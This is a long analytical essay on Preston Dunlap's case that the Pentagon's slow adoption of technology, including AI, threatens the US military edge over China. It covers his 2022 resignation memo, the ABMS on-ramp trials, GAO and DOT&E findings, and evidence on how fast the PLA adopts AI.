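# Preston Dunlap's case that slow adoption of military AI is the greater risk against China

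## Who Preston Dunlap is and what he has said

Preston Dunlap was the first chief architect officer of the US Air Force and Space Force, a civilian post he held from 2019 to 2022. He argues that the Pentagon takes so long to bring new technology, including artificial intelligence, into regular use that the United States could lose its military edge over China. He would rather the armed forces try new technology early, and let some of it fail, than wait years for a product that is out of date when it arrives.

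"Pentagon" here means the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration renamed the Department of War in 2025. The claim that slow adoption is the greater risk is a fair summary of Dunlap's view of how the military buys technology, but the phrase is not his, and no known statement of his compares the danger of delay with the dangers of AI itself.

### How the Pentagon buys technology

The Pentagon uses "acquisition" to mean deciding what equipment it needs, then developing, testing and buying it. The Army, Navy, Air Force, Marines and Space Force each buy their own equipment. Separate combatant commands, such as Indo-Pacific Command, direct the forces that use it.

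In outline, a service first writes a requirement, a document that sets out what the new equipment must do. The equipment then needs a place in the budget. The Pentagon keeps a five-year spending plan, and its staff start work on each year's request about two years before the money arrives, because Congress has to approve it. Once the money arrives, a programme office asks companies for bids and signs a contract. Testers then check the product against the requirement. If it passes, units receive it along with training and spare parts, a step known as fielding.

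This order of events makes some sense for a submarine, since nobody wants to redesign the hull halfway through. But people often find out what they want from software only after using an early version, so requirements written years before tend to describe the wrong thing. Software is also never finished, and companies update it all the time. The defence budget, however, funds development, purchase and upkeep separately, and an update could count as any of the three. AI models may also need retraining whenever conditions in the field stop resembling the data they were trained on.

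Dunlap described a more basic fault in Miller's podcast *Mastering Billion-Dollar Tech Investments & Galactic Defense*, from the second half of 2023. He said he had met acquisition teams across the Pentagon who had never met anyone who would use what they were buying, and that their closest contact with users was a requirements paper from an intermediary.

Small companies have particular trouble with this system. In *The Department of War Just Shot the Accountants and Opted for Speed*, the entrepreneur Steve Blank (2025) called the system before its November 2025 overhaul "impenetrable to startups". Suppose a young firm wins a research contract, builds a prototype and impresses the officers who try it. To sell in quantity, it needs a production contract, which must be funded in a budget that the service may have drawn up before it had heard of the firm. The wait can easily last two years.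 Meanwhile the firm has to pay salaries, and many firms run out of money. This gap between a successful prototype and a large contract is called the "valley of death", and Dunlap brings it up in nearly everything he says.

Others besides Dunlap have criticized the acquisition system. A paper from Senator Wicker's office cites research that found the time needed to develop and buy a military system has more than quadrupled since the 1950s, mainly because of obstacles to making decisions. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, calls in *Scaling Nontraditional Defense Innovation* (2025) for bringing in new suppliers much faster, alongside the established contractors.

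There is less agreement that the rules are at fault. Congress has already created ways around them, as Greenwalt (2024) told the Senate Armed Services Committee. One is the "other transaction", an agreement outside the normal procurement regulations. Another is the "middle tier", a shortened path for things that the services can prototype or field within about five years. Susanna Blume, who used to run the Pentagon's cost-assessment office, goes further in *The Ever-Changing, Unchanged Defense Acquisition System* (2026), an essay for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. Blume points out that governments have reformed acquisition almost continuously for decades and nobody is satisfied yet. Blume suggests that the process may be good enough and that the trouble may lie in how people carry it out. Blume also thinks that politicians who ask for speed rarely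 admit that it will raise costs or lower quality.

If that is right, new rules alone will achieve little. But this is only partly an argument against Dunlap, because some of what he wants, such as buyers who talk to users and firm deadlines, counts as execution in Blume's sense.

### His career

Dunlap spent much of his working life inside the system he later attacked. He has degrees in computer science, political science and operations research (the mathematics of running complex organisations), and he began his career at technology start-ups. In Technology Magazine's article *Preston Dunlap*, he described that period as "five people in a townhouse".

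He then moved to the office of the Secretary of Defense. *Preston Dunlap*, a biography from WestExec Advisors, a consulting firm he now advises, lists him as director of program analysis and as chief of staff for Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, the office that Blume later led. That office advises the secretary on whether programmes are worth their price. Dunlap compares his job there to running an investment committee for a budget of about $700 billion a year. The biography also credits him with incubating more than $250 billion of new programmes, including the B-21 bomber, though many people contribute to programmes of that size.

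In 2014 Dunlap joined the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a university research centre that works largely for the government. The Air Force made him its chief architect in March 2019. Defense Daily reported at the time that his first duty was to lead the Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS), a programme to link sensors, commanders and weapons through shared data networks.

An architect in this sense decides how separate systems should fit together. SmallSat Symposium's *Preston C. Dunlap*, his official biography while in office, says he oversaw the architecture of nearly $70 billion of research, development and acquisition programmes. He has since put the figure at $74 billion. He did not control that money, and wrote in his resignation memo that he had arrived to find "no budget, no authority, no alignment of vision, no people". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air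 Force’s Outgoing 1st Chief Architect Officer Offers 4 Steps*, he had signed on for two years and agreed to stay for a third.

### The resignation memo

Dunlap resigned on Monday 18 April 2022 and posted the memo on LinkedIn the same day. It is both a resignation letter and a manual for his successor. Dunlap called it a "playbook" and has since said that he wrote it with his team. The memo is nine pages long according to Bloomberg's interview with him, which The Japan Times (2022) carried, but eight according to Roza (2022), in *Air Force technology czar compares dealing with Pentagon bureaucracy to fighting gravity*.

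Its theme is "defying gravity", where gravity is everything in a large organisation that drags new ideas down, including tradition, turf, fear of risk, endless analysis and the budget cycle. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon official resigns, issues warning about US losing technological battle* (2022) quotes Dunlap's line that the system tends to "pull everyone and every idea down to the status quo". As an example, he mentions a notice that arrived while he was writing, which said the phone lines at the Pentagon's IT help desk were down.

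The memo then sets out four steps:

- **Shock the system.** Bring in the habits of a commercial technology company, with Elon Musk's SpaceX as the model.
- **Flip the acquisition script.** Buy commercial products that already exist, pay for outcomes instead of detailed specifications, and draw on private capital.
- **Just deliver already.** Break with the habit of planning acquisitions over ten years or more.
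- **Slay the valley of death and scale.** Get promising small firms to large contracts, and make systems share data so that the whole military can use what works.

The first of these is the vaguest, and Roza noted that Dunlap offered few specifics on how to shock a stagnant bureaucracy. Dunlap illustrates the third with an example from the COVID-19 pandemic, when officials were still sharing information by telephone and PowerPoint. He writes that in under 60 days his team got US Northern Command, which is responsible for defending North America, to use software that combined infection data from companies and government agencies and tracked where new hotspots might appear. The memo typically argues this way, using Dunlap's accounts of cases from his own time in office without comparing them with programmes that followed the ordinary process.

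The memo closes with eight habits to avoid, each paired with a better one. For instance, the Pentagon should not distract itself with process when it should be delivering products, or defend its turf when it should be defending the country. One item mentions China: "Compete with each other, when we should be competing with China." The memo is mostly about the Pentagon, though China is the reason for its urgency.

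Dunlap's resignation was also more hopeful than that of Nicolas Chaillan, the Air Force's first chief software officer, who left in 2021 and told the *Financial Times* that the contest with China was effectively over. Dunlap wrote that the Pentagon could still restore its "thinning technological edge."

### What he has said about AI, and what he has not

Most of Dunlap's public statements are about technology in general and mention AI as one item in a list. In Technology Magazine (2021), while still in office, he said that it was better to learn from a failed experiment costing a few dollars than to wait seven years and discover a failure costing billions. That may be the closest he has come to saying that speed matters more than perfection. He was talking about developing systems of any kind, and his remark doesn't cover a product that seems to work but fails after it goes into service.

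In the April 2022 memo, the "firsts" that Dunlap claims for his team include bringing AI into kill chains, the sequences of steps from finding a target to striking it. They also include an algorithm that assigns tasks to sensors in space, in the air and on the ground, and a test in which AI and a 5G network helped a ground-based gun shoot down a cruise missile. In the Bloomberg interview, he said the Pentagon trailed American companies in AI, data, distributed computing, software and cybersecurity. He added that the government should be braver about running tests that might fail at first, both of AI algorithms and of hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound.

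He addressed the subject most directly the next day, 19 April, in Fox News' *Tech concerns lead to resignation of top Pentagon official*. He said the commercial sector had overtaken the armed forces in areas like AI, where they used to lead. He added that anyone with money and expertise, including rivals, can get commercial technology, partly because American society is so open. He wanted the Pentagon to be at least as good as those rivals at adopting what American companies make. He cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a warning against complacency and said troops should always have the most modern weapons, data and AI, so that they can deter a war or win one.

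All this came seven months before the release of ChatGPT. The AI Dunlap had in mind was software for sorting sensor data and speeding up targeting. No one was yet planning to buy AI agents like those of 2026.

He said a little more after leaving. In the 2023 podcast he described AI and autonomy as cutting across all the hardware he found interesting, while apologising for bringing up "the trendy thing", and he mentioned language models once, as something that better chips would improve. In an undated radio interview with Federal News Network, apparently from about the same period, he spoke of using machine learning to combine commercial and government satellite data into a single picture. He made no argument about AI itself in either interview. He did refine his general case in the podcast, telling the hosts that slow delivery was "more in my view, like a symptom than the problem". He blamed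 a lack of urgency and focus, and the distance between the people who buy a system and the people who use it.

No later statement by Dunlap on military AI has come to light, although the technology had changed a great deal by late 2026. His statements do not address several subjects that now dominate discussion of military AI. One is assurance, meaning the testing and other evidence that an AI system is reliable, controllable and lawful in its intended use. Another is misalignment, in which a system pursues aims or uses means that its developers and users did not intend. He also has not discussed whether a race with China might push both countries to cut safety work.

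A few remarks come close. In the podcast he called safety of "preeminent importance" in military settings, but he was talking about pilots who report unidentified objects. In the radio interview he asked for international "rules of the road" for activity in space. He also said in passing on the podcast that "reliability has to be high" for a class of long-lived, expensive equipment, such as a nuclear submarine, before explaining how to deliver other things fast. So he accepts that some systems should not be rushed. He did not say whether an AI that helps to choose targets is more like the submarine or more like an office app, and much of the argument over his position depends on the answer.

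### His business interests

As he was leaving the Pentagon, Dunlap told Bloomberg that he planned to start a space software company focused on satellites, data and AI. By 2023 he was running Arkenstone Ventures, a firm he founded. It advises and helps finance companies in fields such as AI, autonomy and space. It also works with private equity and other investors to put larger sums into companies that have outgrown early venture capital.

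SmallSat Symposium's *Preston Dunlap*, a biography for a 2025 industry conference, lists him as lead independent director of Pixxel, a satellite-imaging company, and senior external adviser to the consultancy Bain & Company. He is also a senior adviser at WestExec and has advised SOSi, a government contractor.

If the Pentagon bought more commercial technology and moved young companies more quickly to large contracts, as he proposes, firms like those he advises and invests in would be worth more. Venture capitalists put a record $19 billion into defence and aerospace companies in 2025, according to CNAS. Dunlap also has a business tie to one of the people who have praised him. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, told Bloomberg in 2022 that his departure was "a loss". He later became an adviser at WestExec, which she co-founded.

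None of this makes him wrong. He was already making the case for quick, cheap experiments in 2021, while working for the government, and by his own account he started Arkenstone because he had watched good companies get stuck between a first contract and a large one. But he has had a financial stake in faster buying since 2022, and he has a personal interest in his accounts of what went well under him.

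## How slow adoption could cost the United States its lead over China

Dunlap has never set out his case about China as one continuous argument. His statements from April 2022 do fit together as a chain of five claims, though he made only three of them outright:

1. American companies are ahead of the Pentagon in data, software, AI and cybersecurity. Dunlap said this himself, in the interview that The Japan Times carried, and added that "we've got to catch up".
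2. Rivals can get the same technology. He said this too. On television the day after he resigned, as Hill (2022), in *Pentagon official resigns, sounds alarm about US losing technological edge*, reported, he named two routes: rivals' own economies and the openness of American society.
3. The advantage therefore goes to the military that puts the technology to use faster. This is an inference. Dunlap said only that he wanted the country to "adapt and adopt the technologies of our own companies".
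4. Whatever the Pentagon produces is "too often obsolete" by the time it is ready. The words come from his resignation memo.
5. Deterrence weakens as a result. This is partly an inference. He said troops need modern weapons and AI to deter a war, but not how far behind they would have to fall before an enemy felt bolder.

Few people would now dispute that companies are ahead of the military in AI. The Pentagon's most advanced systems depend on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (Elbaum, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*). According to a National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency official cited in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, the military could once process fewer than 100 targets a day. Image-recognition software in Maven, its targeting system, raised that to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's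 Claude raised it to 5,000. Meanwhile, the manager of an Army AI project said in 2024 that the Army's own data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled.

The other four claims need more testing.

### Whether China can get the same technology

The best Chinese models are close behind the American ones, and many of them are open-weight, so anyone, including the PLA, can download them and run them on their own computers. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by taking an open-weight model's score on a common index and finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached it. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released its files on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day every day until someone releases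 a better open model. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, puts the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months.

Neither figure counts unreleased models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private, which would make the true American lead longer. But an unreleased model only helps the Pentagon if the company lets the Pentagon use it. Elbaum wants military liaisons inside the AI companies and a period of exclusive military access to breakthrough abilities before their public release.

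Chinese firms can also learn from American models through distillation, in which a developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains a cheaper one on the answers. This works even on closed models, because the developer doesn't need to see inside them. Elbaum calls distillation a major reason the American lead has shrunk, and argues that it makes export controls on chips insufficient. On one public leaderboard, the lead fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7% in 2026, but the drop alone doesn't show how much distillation contributed. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) reports that Moonshot credits its own architecture for the gains in its earlier Kimi K3, and adds that K3.1 Pro arrived after American companies had tightened their defences against distillation. This suggests that Moonshot's progress may not have depended on distillation, though the company could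 have collected material before the defences went up.

Whether Chinese firms copied hardly matters to Dunlap's argument, because he allowed for both possibilities. They would have used the open American market if they copied and their own economy if they did not.

His claim is weaker on hardware, because China can get much of the technology but not in the same quantity as the United States. US firms control roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms around 10%, according to an article in Foreign Affairs. Even if two militaries have equally good models, the one that can run fewer copies benefits less. The PLA evidently wants better chips. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found PLA requests for processors designed by Nvidia and AMD, and others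 for Chinese language models trained on American hardware.

### A hypothetical example of adoption lag

In a hypothetical case, Chinese models trail American ones by three months, which is close to the estimates above, and a new model takes 18 months to reach Chinese units but 36 months to reach American units. Chinese units would then receive a given level of ability 3 + 18 = 21 months after an American company first reached it, while American units would receive it after 36 months. American units would be 15 months behind Chinese units, even though American laboratories are three months ahead.

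Changing one assumption at a time shows where the result comes from:

| Assumption changed | Age in US units | Age in Chinese units | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 months | 21 months | US technology 15 months older |
| Chinese models trail by 6 months | 36 months | 24 months | US technology 12 months older |
| US adoption takes 18 months | 18 months | 21 months | US technology 3 months newer |
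| Chinese adoption takes 36 months | 36 months | 39 months | US technology 3 months newer |

In the example, doubling the American lead in models makes little difference, but halving the Pentagon's adoption time reverses the outcome. This is the best case for Dunlap's emphasis on adoption, though it depends heavily on the 18-month difference between the two militaries, which the example simply assumes.

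The calculation also makes the less obvious assumption that a model arrives only once, so an American unit that gets regular updates afterwards would be better off than the table suggests. It leaves out how many units get the model and whether they use it. It also assumes that newer models are enough of an improvement to matter. That is doubtful for some jobs, since Steckler cites research suggesting that the kind of image-recognition model traditionally put on drones has roughly stopped improving on the leading tests. A 15-month-old model for spotting tanks may be fine, but 15 months is a long time for AI agents, which have been improving quickly.

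### How fast the PLA adopts AI

Much of the public evidence on the PLA comes from its own public notices. Probasco and colleagues gathered more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, in which the PLA invited companies to bid for work. They picked out the relevant documents with keywords and a language model, then read a large share by hand. The PLA asked for AI to find ships and submarines, merge data from different sensors, detect intruders on its networks and help commanders choose targets. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. In many requests, the PLA gave the winning company only three to six months to finish.

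The PLA looks many times faster than the Pentagon when measured from signing a contract to completing a project, but most of these projects had small budgets, and none of the requests was for a major weapon. They look like trials, which the Pentagon can also run quickly. The Pentagon's trouble tends to come afterwards, in the valley of death, and the PLA may have the same problem. Probasco and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the projects produced anything that worked, or whether any unit adopted it.

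The same three researchers are bolder in *China's AI Arsenal* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), where they write that the PLA "is delivering", though the example that follows is of drone swarms it is still developing. They also argue that the outcome will depend on which side can develop and scale up improvements faster, which is very close to the step Dunlap left unstated.

The PLA has obstacles of its own. In many of its requests, the PLA required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which shuts out some of the newest firms, though it has also asked for models from DeepSeek, founded in 2023. State-owned companies still lead in AI contracts, according to CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, though newer suppliers now play a substantial part. The PLA has little combat experience and lacks much of the data needed to train military AI, such as the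 electronic signatures of foreign radars. China's leaders also distrust their officers' judgement, so AI advice appeals to them, but inexperienced officers may be poor at noticing when the advice is wrong.

In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article for the US Army War College, Ruzic (2026) makes a comparison similar to the hypothetical example, arguing that Western programmes take five to ten years while adversaries adapt in six to 18 months. Ruzic also writes that "speed matters more than perfection", a phrase that sums up Dunlap's position but is not known to be his.

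The two figures measure different things. Five to ten years is the time from a concept to a new system in service. The evidence for quick adaptation comes mainly from Russia's changes to a weapon it already had, the Lancet, an exploding drone that costs $30,000 to $35,000. When crews report a problem, the manufacturer responds within weeks. Russia is also at war, which speeds up adaptation. Ruzic acknowledges that the account of China is deduced from outward signs, because Chinese institutions are opaque. This evidence doesn't show how long an AI model takes to get from a Chinese laboratory to a Chinese brigade, so the 18 months in the example could be about right or far too short.

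### How late the Pentagon is

The figures for the United States are firmer. They come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that the average time for a major weapon programme to deliver a capability has risen to more than 12 years. GAO expects the average to keep rising because several programmes have postponed intermediate steps without moving their final dates.

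This measure has not improved since Dunlap complained of ten-year planning in his memo. But the 12-year average is for major weapons, so it would be wrong to use it in place of the 36 months in the example. Software can be adopted much faster, as the addition of Claude to Maven shows.

GAO also found that some fast-track programmes were delayed because they started too early, which fits Dunlap's diagnosis less well. Between 2018 and 2025, 40 programmes entered the middle tier, the Pentagon's shortened path. Eighteen of them started with technology that was not ready, and GAO says this held up delivery. An Army headset that overlays digital information on a soldier's view has fared worse. GAO found that after three separate attempts over eight years, the Army still had no operational version.

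A military can end up with obsolete equipment by keeping it too long, as well as by receiving it late. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, describes how the Army began pairing Apache helicopters with the Shadow drone in 2014. The Shadow was ageing, took a long time to launch and could not fly in weather that the Apache could handle. Some units left it behind when they deployed. The Army nevertheless kept the arrangement until 2025 and named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing.

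Units can also turn down software that is ready for them. During the fighting with Yemen's Houthi forces in 2024, a warship captain put off installing an AI-based update because of doubts about using it in combat. Steckler lists eight kinds of barriers to military AI: slow bureaucracy, technical limits, culture, politics, industrial capacity, testing, the work of fitting new tools into units, and the need for human approval. Dunlap's complaints cover bureaucracy and culture well, but he says much less about the kind of doubts that delayed the ship's update, which faster buying would not have resolved.

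Some American projects move quickly. SpektreWorks, a firm with perhaps as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for LUCAS, a cheap attack drone copied from an Iranian design. The drone was flying in combat less than a year later. The Biden administration launched Replicator in 2023 to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years. Ruzic cites it as a model of speed, but Steckler reports that it had delivered only hundreds of drones by its August 2025 deadline. The Pentagon's record is therefore too mixed to be summed up by a single adoption time, whether 36 months or 12 years.

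### A thinning edge or a lost race

In 2021 Nicolas Chaillan, the former Air Force software chief, said that the United States was losing the AI race to China. His claim went further than Dunlap's description of a "thinning" edge, which implied that the United States was still ahead. The two men had much the same grievance. According to Roza, Chaillan resigned because he no longer thought it worth fighting the whole bureaucracy to fix basic computer problems.

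Other officials who issued warnings in April 2022 also did not go as far as Chaillan. According to The Japan Times, Michael Brown, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, told senators that slowness in inventing and adopting technology was a "glaring weakness" and that the country risked falling behind.

On AI models and chips, the evidence from 2026 supports Dunlap's version. America's lead in models has narrowed to a few months, but its lead in computing power is large. The Georgetown researchers, who are concerned about China, write in Foreign Affairs that the US military also keeps its advantages in technical talent and operational experience. Chaillan could still be right about the use of AI in the field, where a country with slightly worse models might pull ahead. The procurement requests don't show which country is ahead there, because they record only what the PLA wanted to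 buy.

### Whether slower adoption weakens deterrence

The last step in Dunlap's argument has the least support in his own words. Roza's fuller quotation shows that the memo's warning of "devastating strategic consequences" was about what Dunlap thought would happen if the Pentagon lost touch with America's innovative companies. He came closer to making the argument in the television interview where he cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine. According to Hill's report, he said it was "very easy to roll into complacency" without an obvious threat, but he did not say whose complacency he meant or what better technology would have changed.

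The war in Ukraine has since given Dunlap's case some support. Senior Ukrainians at first resisted small piloted drones because they seemed low-tech, Steckler writes, and accepted them only when troops at the front needed them. Ukraine now uses roughly 9,000 drones a day. Navigation software has raised the share that reach their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%, and one Ukrainian company sells an AI guidance unit for $300. Each drone still needs at least one human pilot, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025. This is good evidence for fast adoption, but weaker evidence for Dunlap's wish that troops always have the most modern technology, since much of what worked was cheap and fairly simple. The evidence also comes from a war that deterrence had failed to prevent.

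The 2026 war with Iran is a harder case for Dunlap, because adopting AI quickly helped the US military strike faster but did not achieve the aims of the war. The military struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Steckler concludes that the AI-assisted strikes brought no strategic success and did not change how America fights. Steckler also compares the strike count to the tallies of sorties and bombs in Vietnam, which were a notoriously poor guide to who was winning.

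AI could still matter against China. In its requests, the PLA particularly emphasizes finding American ships and submarines, and in a naval war the side that finds the other first may get to shoot first. Deterrence also depends on what the other side believes. According to the Georgetown researchers in Foreign Affairs, Beijing thinks the military that is better at developing and adopting AI will gain a major advantage in future wars. If so, a visible American lag could embolden Chinese leaders even if they overrate the technology. This is plausible, but it is a guess about how those leaders would weigh AI against other deterrents, such as nuclear weapons and America's allies.

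Dunlap's case is stronger on the time it takes to catch up. Steckler expects a major war with China to end budget disputes and remove much of the paperwork, but not to produce trained units or replace the Chinese batteries and other parts that American drones depend on. Even familiar equipment takes time to bring into use. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send Ukraine F-16s, a fighter that has been flying since the 1970s, and the first ones arrived in August 2024. Ukrainian pilots needed several more months before they could fly them consistently.

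## Fast trials and commercial buying, and what they delivered

Dunlap used ABMS, the Air Force's data-sharing programme, to try his method for getting technology into use faster. The programme is the best available test of that method. It produced impressive demonstrations within a year or so, but units waited much longer for anything they could use every day.

### How an on-ramp works

Dunlap's method centred on field trials called on-ramps. He put military users in charge of each one and fixed a date a few months ahead, so a failure would lose the Air Force only that much time. The users set a problem they faced, companies and the services brought whatever they could get working in time, and the users tried it out. If something worked, the next step was to move it into a purchasing programme or buy it directly as a commercial product.

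Dunlap told Miller in 2023 that he had set a four-month cycle for on-ramps. *Dominating the Next-Gen Battlespace* (2021), an article in US Northern Command's magazine The Watch, gives the same interval, but Breaking Defense reports four on-ramps a year, or one every three months. The early pace was slower than either, with the first on-ramp in December 2019 and the second starting at the end of August 2020, after the pandemic had begun.

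Dunlap blames slow delivery on a lack of urgency, which he meant the deadline to correct. A start-up has to ship a product before its money runs out, but a government office faces no such pressure. So he wanted a date on which a team with nothing to show would be embarrassed in front of its customers. He told Miller that some of the largest companies in the country were "bending over backwards" to change their products in time.

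Dunlap also thought that buyers were too far from users. He let users run the trials and began appointing product managers in place of programme managers. He explained that a product manager cares about building something, while a programme manager may only manage the schedule. Some of his product managers were military operators, who worked alongside acquisition specialists.

The contracts were short too. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2020), an audit of ABMS, describes a plan to split development into efforts of four to six months. Companies would have to compete more often, giving unfamiliar firms more chances to win work, and the Air Force could drop a failing project without being tied to one contractor for years.

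Buying from many firms only helps if their products can exchange data, so Dunlap also wanted open technical standards that any supplier could build to. According to Roza, Dunlap wrote in his resignation memo that the Air Force had previously lacked a technical plan for how its platforms should work together, and that he "found that absence scary".

### What the trials showed

The first on-ramp was a three-day exercise at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. One technology in development was gatewayONE, meant to let different aircraft and other platforms communicate through government-owned systems. The Air Force had awarded about $8 million in contracts for it. GAO found that the December 2019 demonstration moved some data but did not directly address gatewayONE's purpose.

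The second on-ramp was much bigger. Defense Daily's *ABMS Test Validates Cloud Computing for Military, Roper Says* reports that 70 industry teams and 65 government teams took part. About 1,500 people at sites from Maryland to Nevada had to defend the United States against simulated attacks. In the best-known part, an Army howitzer used a hypervelocity projectile, a very fast guided shell, to shoot down a drone that stood in for a cruise missile.

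Before the shot, radars, acoustic sensors and camera towers sent data over 4G and 5G networks to the cloud, where AI software combined it into a single picture. Will Roper, the Air Force's acquisition chief, told reporters that this took seconds instead of the 20 or 30 minutes it once would have. General Glen VanHerck, the head of Northern Command, said the system's confidence about the threat increased with repeated detections. According to The Watch, VanHerck also stressed that ABMS helps people make decisions and does not replace them.

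This was a technical achievement, but it is hard to say how much was due to AI. Roper gave a good deal of credit to the projectile, which he called "exceptionally smart". Neither he nor VanHerck gave an error rate in these remarks, and the crews in a planned exercise know that an attack is coming. The result shows that the chain from sensor to gun could work, but not how often it would work against an enemy jamming the networks.

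Dunlap's memo lists other successes, including getting the F-22 and F-35, two stealth fighters with incompatible data links, to share data through a U-2 spy plane that translated between them. But the ability was slow to reach the fleet. GAO reported in January 2023 that the Air Force had dropped the F-22 connection from the first planned release of ABMS.

The pandemic data system is better evidence for Dunlap, because people used it for real work within 60 days. Roza quotes his description of it as "perhaps the most comprehensive data environment in the country at the time". It had much of what his method calls for: a command with an urgent problem, existing data sources, and software deliverable over a network. But the urgency came from the pandemic, and the system did not have to win funding year after year to be useful.

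### The objections from GAO, Congress and Kendall

GAO's 2020 audit was the first serious criticism of the method. GAO found that the Air Force had started work on ABMS without firm requirements, a plan for getting mature technology, a cost estimate or an analysis of whether it could afford the result. The Air Force had named 28 development areas, but its draft descriptions left out basics such as how much data the cloud system would have to store. It also hadn't decided what would follow the early demonstrations.

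GAO had reason to worry about ABMS, given the Pentagon's earlier attempts to build large military networks. One of them, the Army's Future Combat System, was supposed to tie together 18 manned and unmanned systems but was canceled in 2011, partly because critical technologies were not ready. Air Force officials replied that ABMS would avoid this problem by using only mature technology. GAO answered that they could not know whether the technology was mature until they had worked out what they needed. Dunlap's old office, Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, also judged ABMS high-risk.

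General David Goldfein, then the Air Force's chief of staff, objected that the audit had left out classified information and the results of a recent demonstration, according to Defense Daily's *Goldfein*. GAO disputed the claim about classified information.

Dunlap's approach answers part of the criticism. He wanted to break the habit of writing detailed requirements years in advance, and an honest plan for fast-changing software will have gaps. But GAO wanted a rough cost estimate that officials would revise as they learned more, which the Air Force could produce without freezing the design or giving up quick trials.

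Congress was already asking for quarterly briefings. The Air Force requested $302 million for ABMS in fiscal 2021, and Congress provided about half.

The GAO audit supports Dunlap on one point, his complaint that he arrived with no authority. It found that his powers were unclear. He could choose and fund ABMS projects, but other officials kept control of related programmes, and no document specified whether he could change those programmes' priorities or move their money. He could therefore arrange a successful trial and still have no way to make anyone buy the product.

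In November 2020 the Air Force gave the job of buying ABMS equipment to its Rapid Capabilities Office and left Dunlap in charge of the on-ramp trials. This gave the purchasing to professional buyers but separated it from the trials, which was awkward for a method that relied on moving quickly from trial to purchase.

Frank Kendall became secretary of the Air Force in July 2021 and soon ended plans for further on-ramps. Breaking Defense quotes his view that ABMS had not focused enough on "specific, measurable improvements and operational outcomes". He would accept experiments only if they led to real improvements in operations or made a later purchase less risky. In March 2022, he told a conference that the service "can't invest in everything", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

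Dunlap told Miller that the on-ramps had been "pretty successful", citing the culture they created and the way they brought companies, users and buyers together. Kendall was applying a different standard. A trial can change how people work without leaving a unit better equipped, so both men could be right. But in his own memo, Dunlap tells the Pentagon to focus on output metrics instead of input metrics, and by that test Kendall's argument is stronger. The numbers of teams and sites are inputs. Roper's reduction from 20 or 30 minutes to seconds is closer to an output, but it came from an exercise.

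Despite this dispute, the two men agreed on other points. Kendall praised Dunlap's performance when Dunlap resigned, and said the Air Force still had nobody in charge of the overall design of systems that must work together. He wanted the person in that job to have more responsibility than Dunlap had. In September 2022 the Air Force merged the old chief architect's office with the ABMS team from the Rapid Capabilities Office, under Brigadier General Luke Cropsey.

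### From demonstration to daily use

In the Air & Space Forces Association's *A Fireside Chat with Brig. Gen. Luke C. G. Cropsey* (2023), Cropsey said the on-ramps had a significant effect on how the Air Force understood the use of commercial technology, and that the Rapid Capabilities Office then added "acquisition rigor". He had also learned to concentrate on one operational problem at a time instead of trying to do everything at once. He said the name ABMS could by then mean any of five different things.

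The programme's clearest product is Cloud-Based Command and Control, a set of applications for people who monitor North American airspace. It can show more than 750 radar feeds in one display, according to The War Zone's *North American Airspace Defense Getting Cloud-Based Backbone Next Month*. DefenseScoop's *Air Force deploys cloud-based C2 capability to all NORAD air defense sectors* (2024) reported that the software had reached every air defence sector in NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command, by September 2024. Cropsey said it was running and in use, according to Defense One (2024).

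Roper had called cloud computing ready for the field after the second on-ramp, in September 2020. It took another four years for a cloud system to reach all the sectors, though the software was probably different from what Roper saw. Four years is quick compared with the 12-year average for major weapons, but slow for a method built around four-month cycles.

Even then, the military had not finished checking how well the software worked. *Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS)*, a report on fiscal 2024 by DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent testing office, says the Air Force had released new versions every quarter since June 2023. Its testers had watched each release, an approach Dunlap might have wanted. But they postponed the first formal assessment under operational conditions because the software was immature. DOT&E expected to give the results in a classified report in fiscal 2026. Units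 had adopted the software before the testers could say whether it was effective or could withstand a cyberattack.

This sequence has some advantages, because daily use exposes faults that a test may miss. But it is easier to defend for a radar display that people can compare with the old one than for software that recommends targets.

Later trials run by other parts of the Pentagon suggest that the on-ramp method can lead to adoption. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) describes the Global Information Dominance Experiments, which take place about every three months. Each focuses on a specific mission or region and uses live data on units' existing networks, so units can keep using the tools that work. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, told GAO that tools from one of these events let it identify and act on ten times as many targets a day. This is the kind of measured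 result Kendall had asked for, but it doesn't show whether the targets were the right ones.

The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps runs its own trials on a similar cycle, and reported making 62 software updates in ten months during a deployment. Yet GAO found that organisations did not widely share what they learned, so others risked solving the same problems again. The services were still building their networks largely in isolation. A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely saw the original ambition of connecting every sensor to every shooter as unrealistic and unhelpful.

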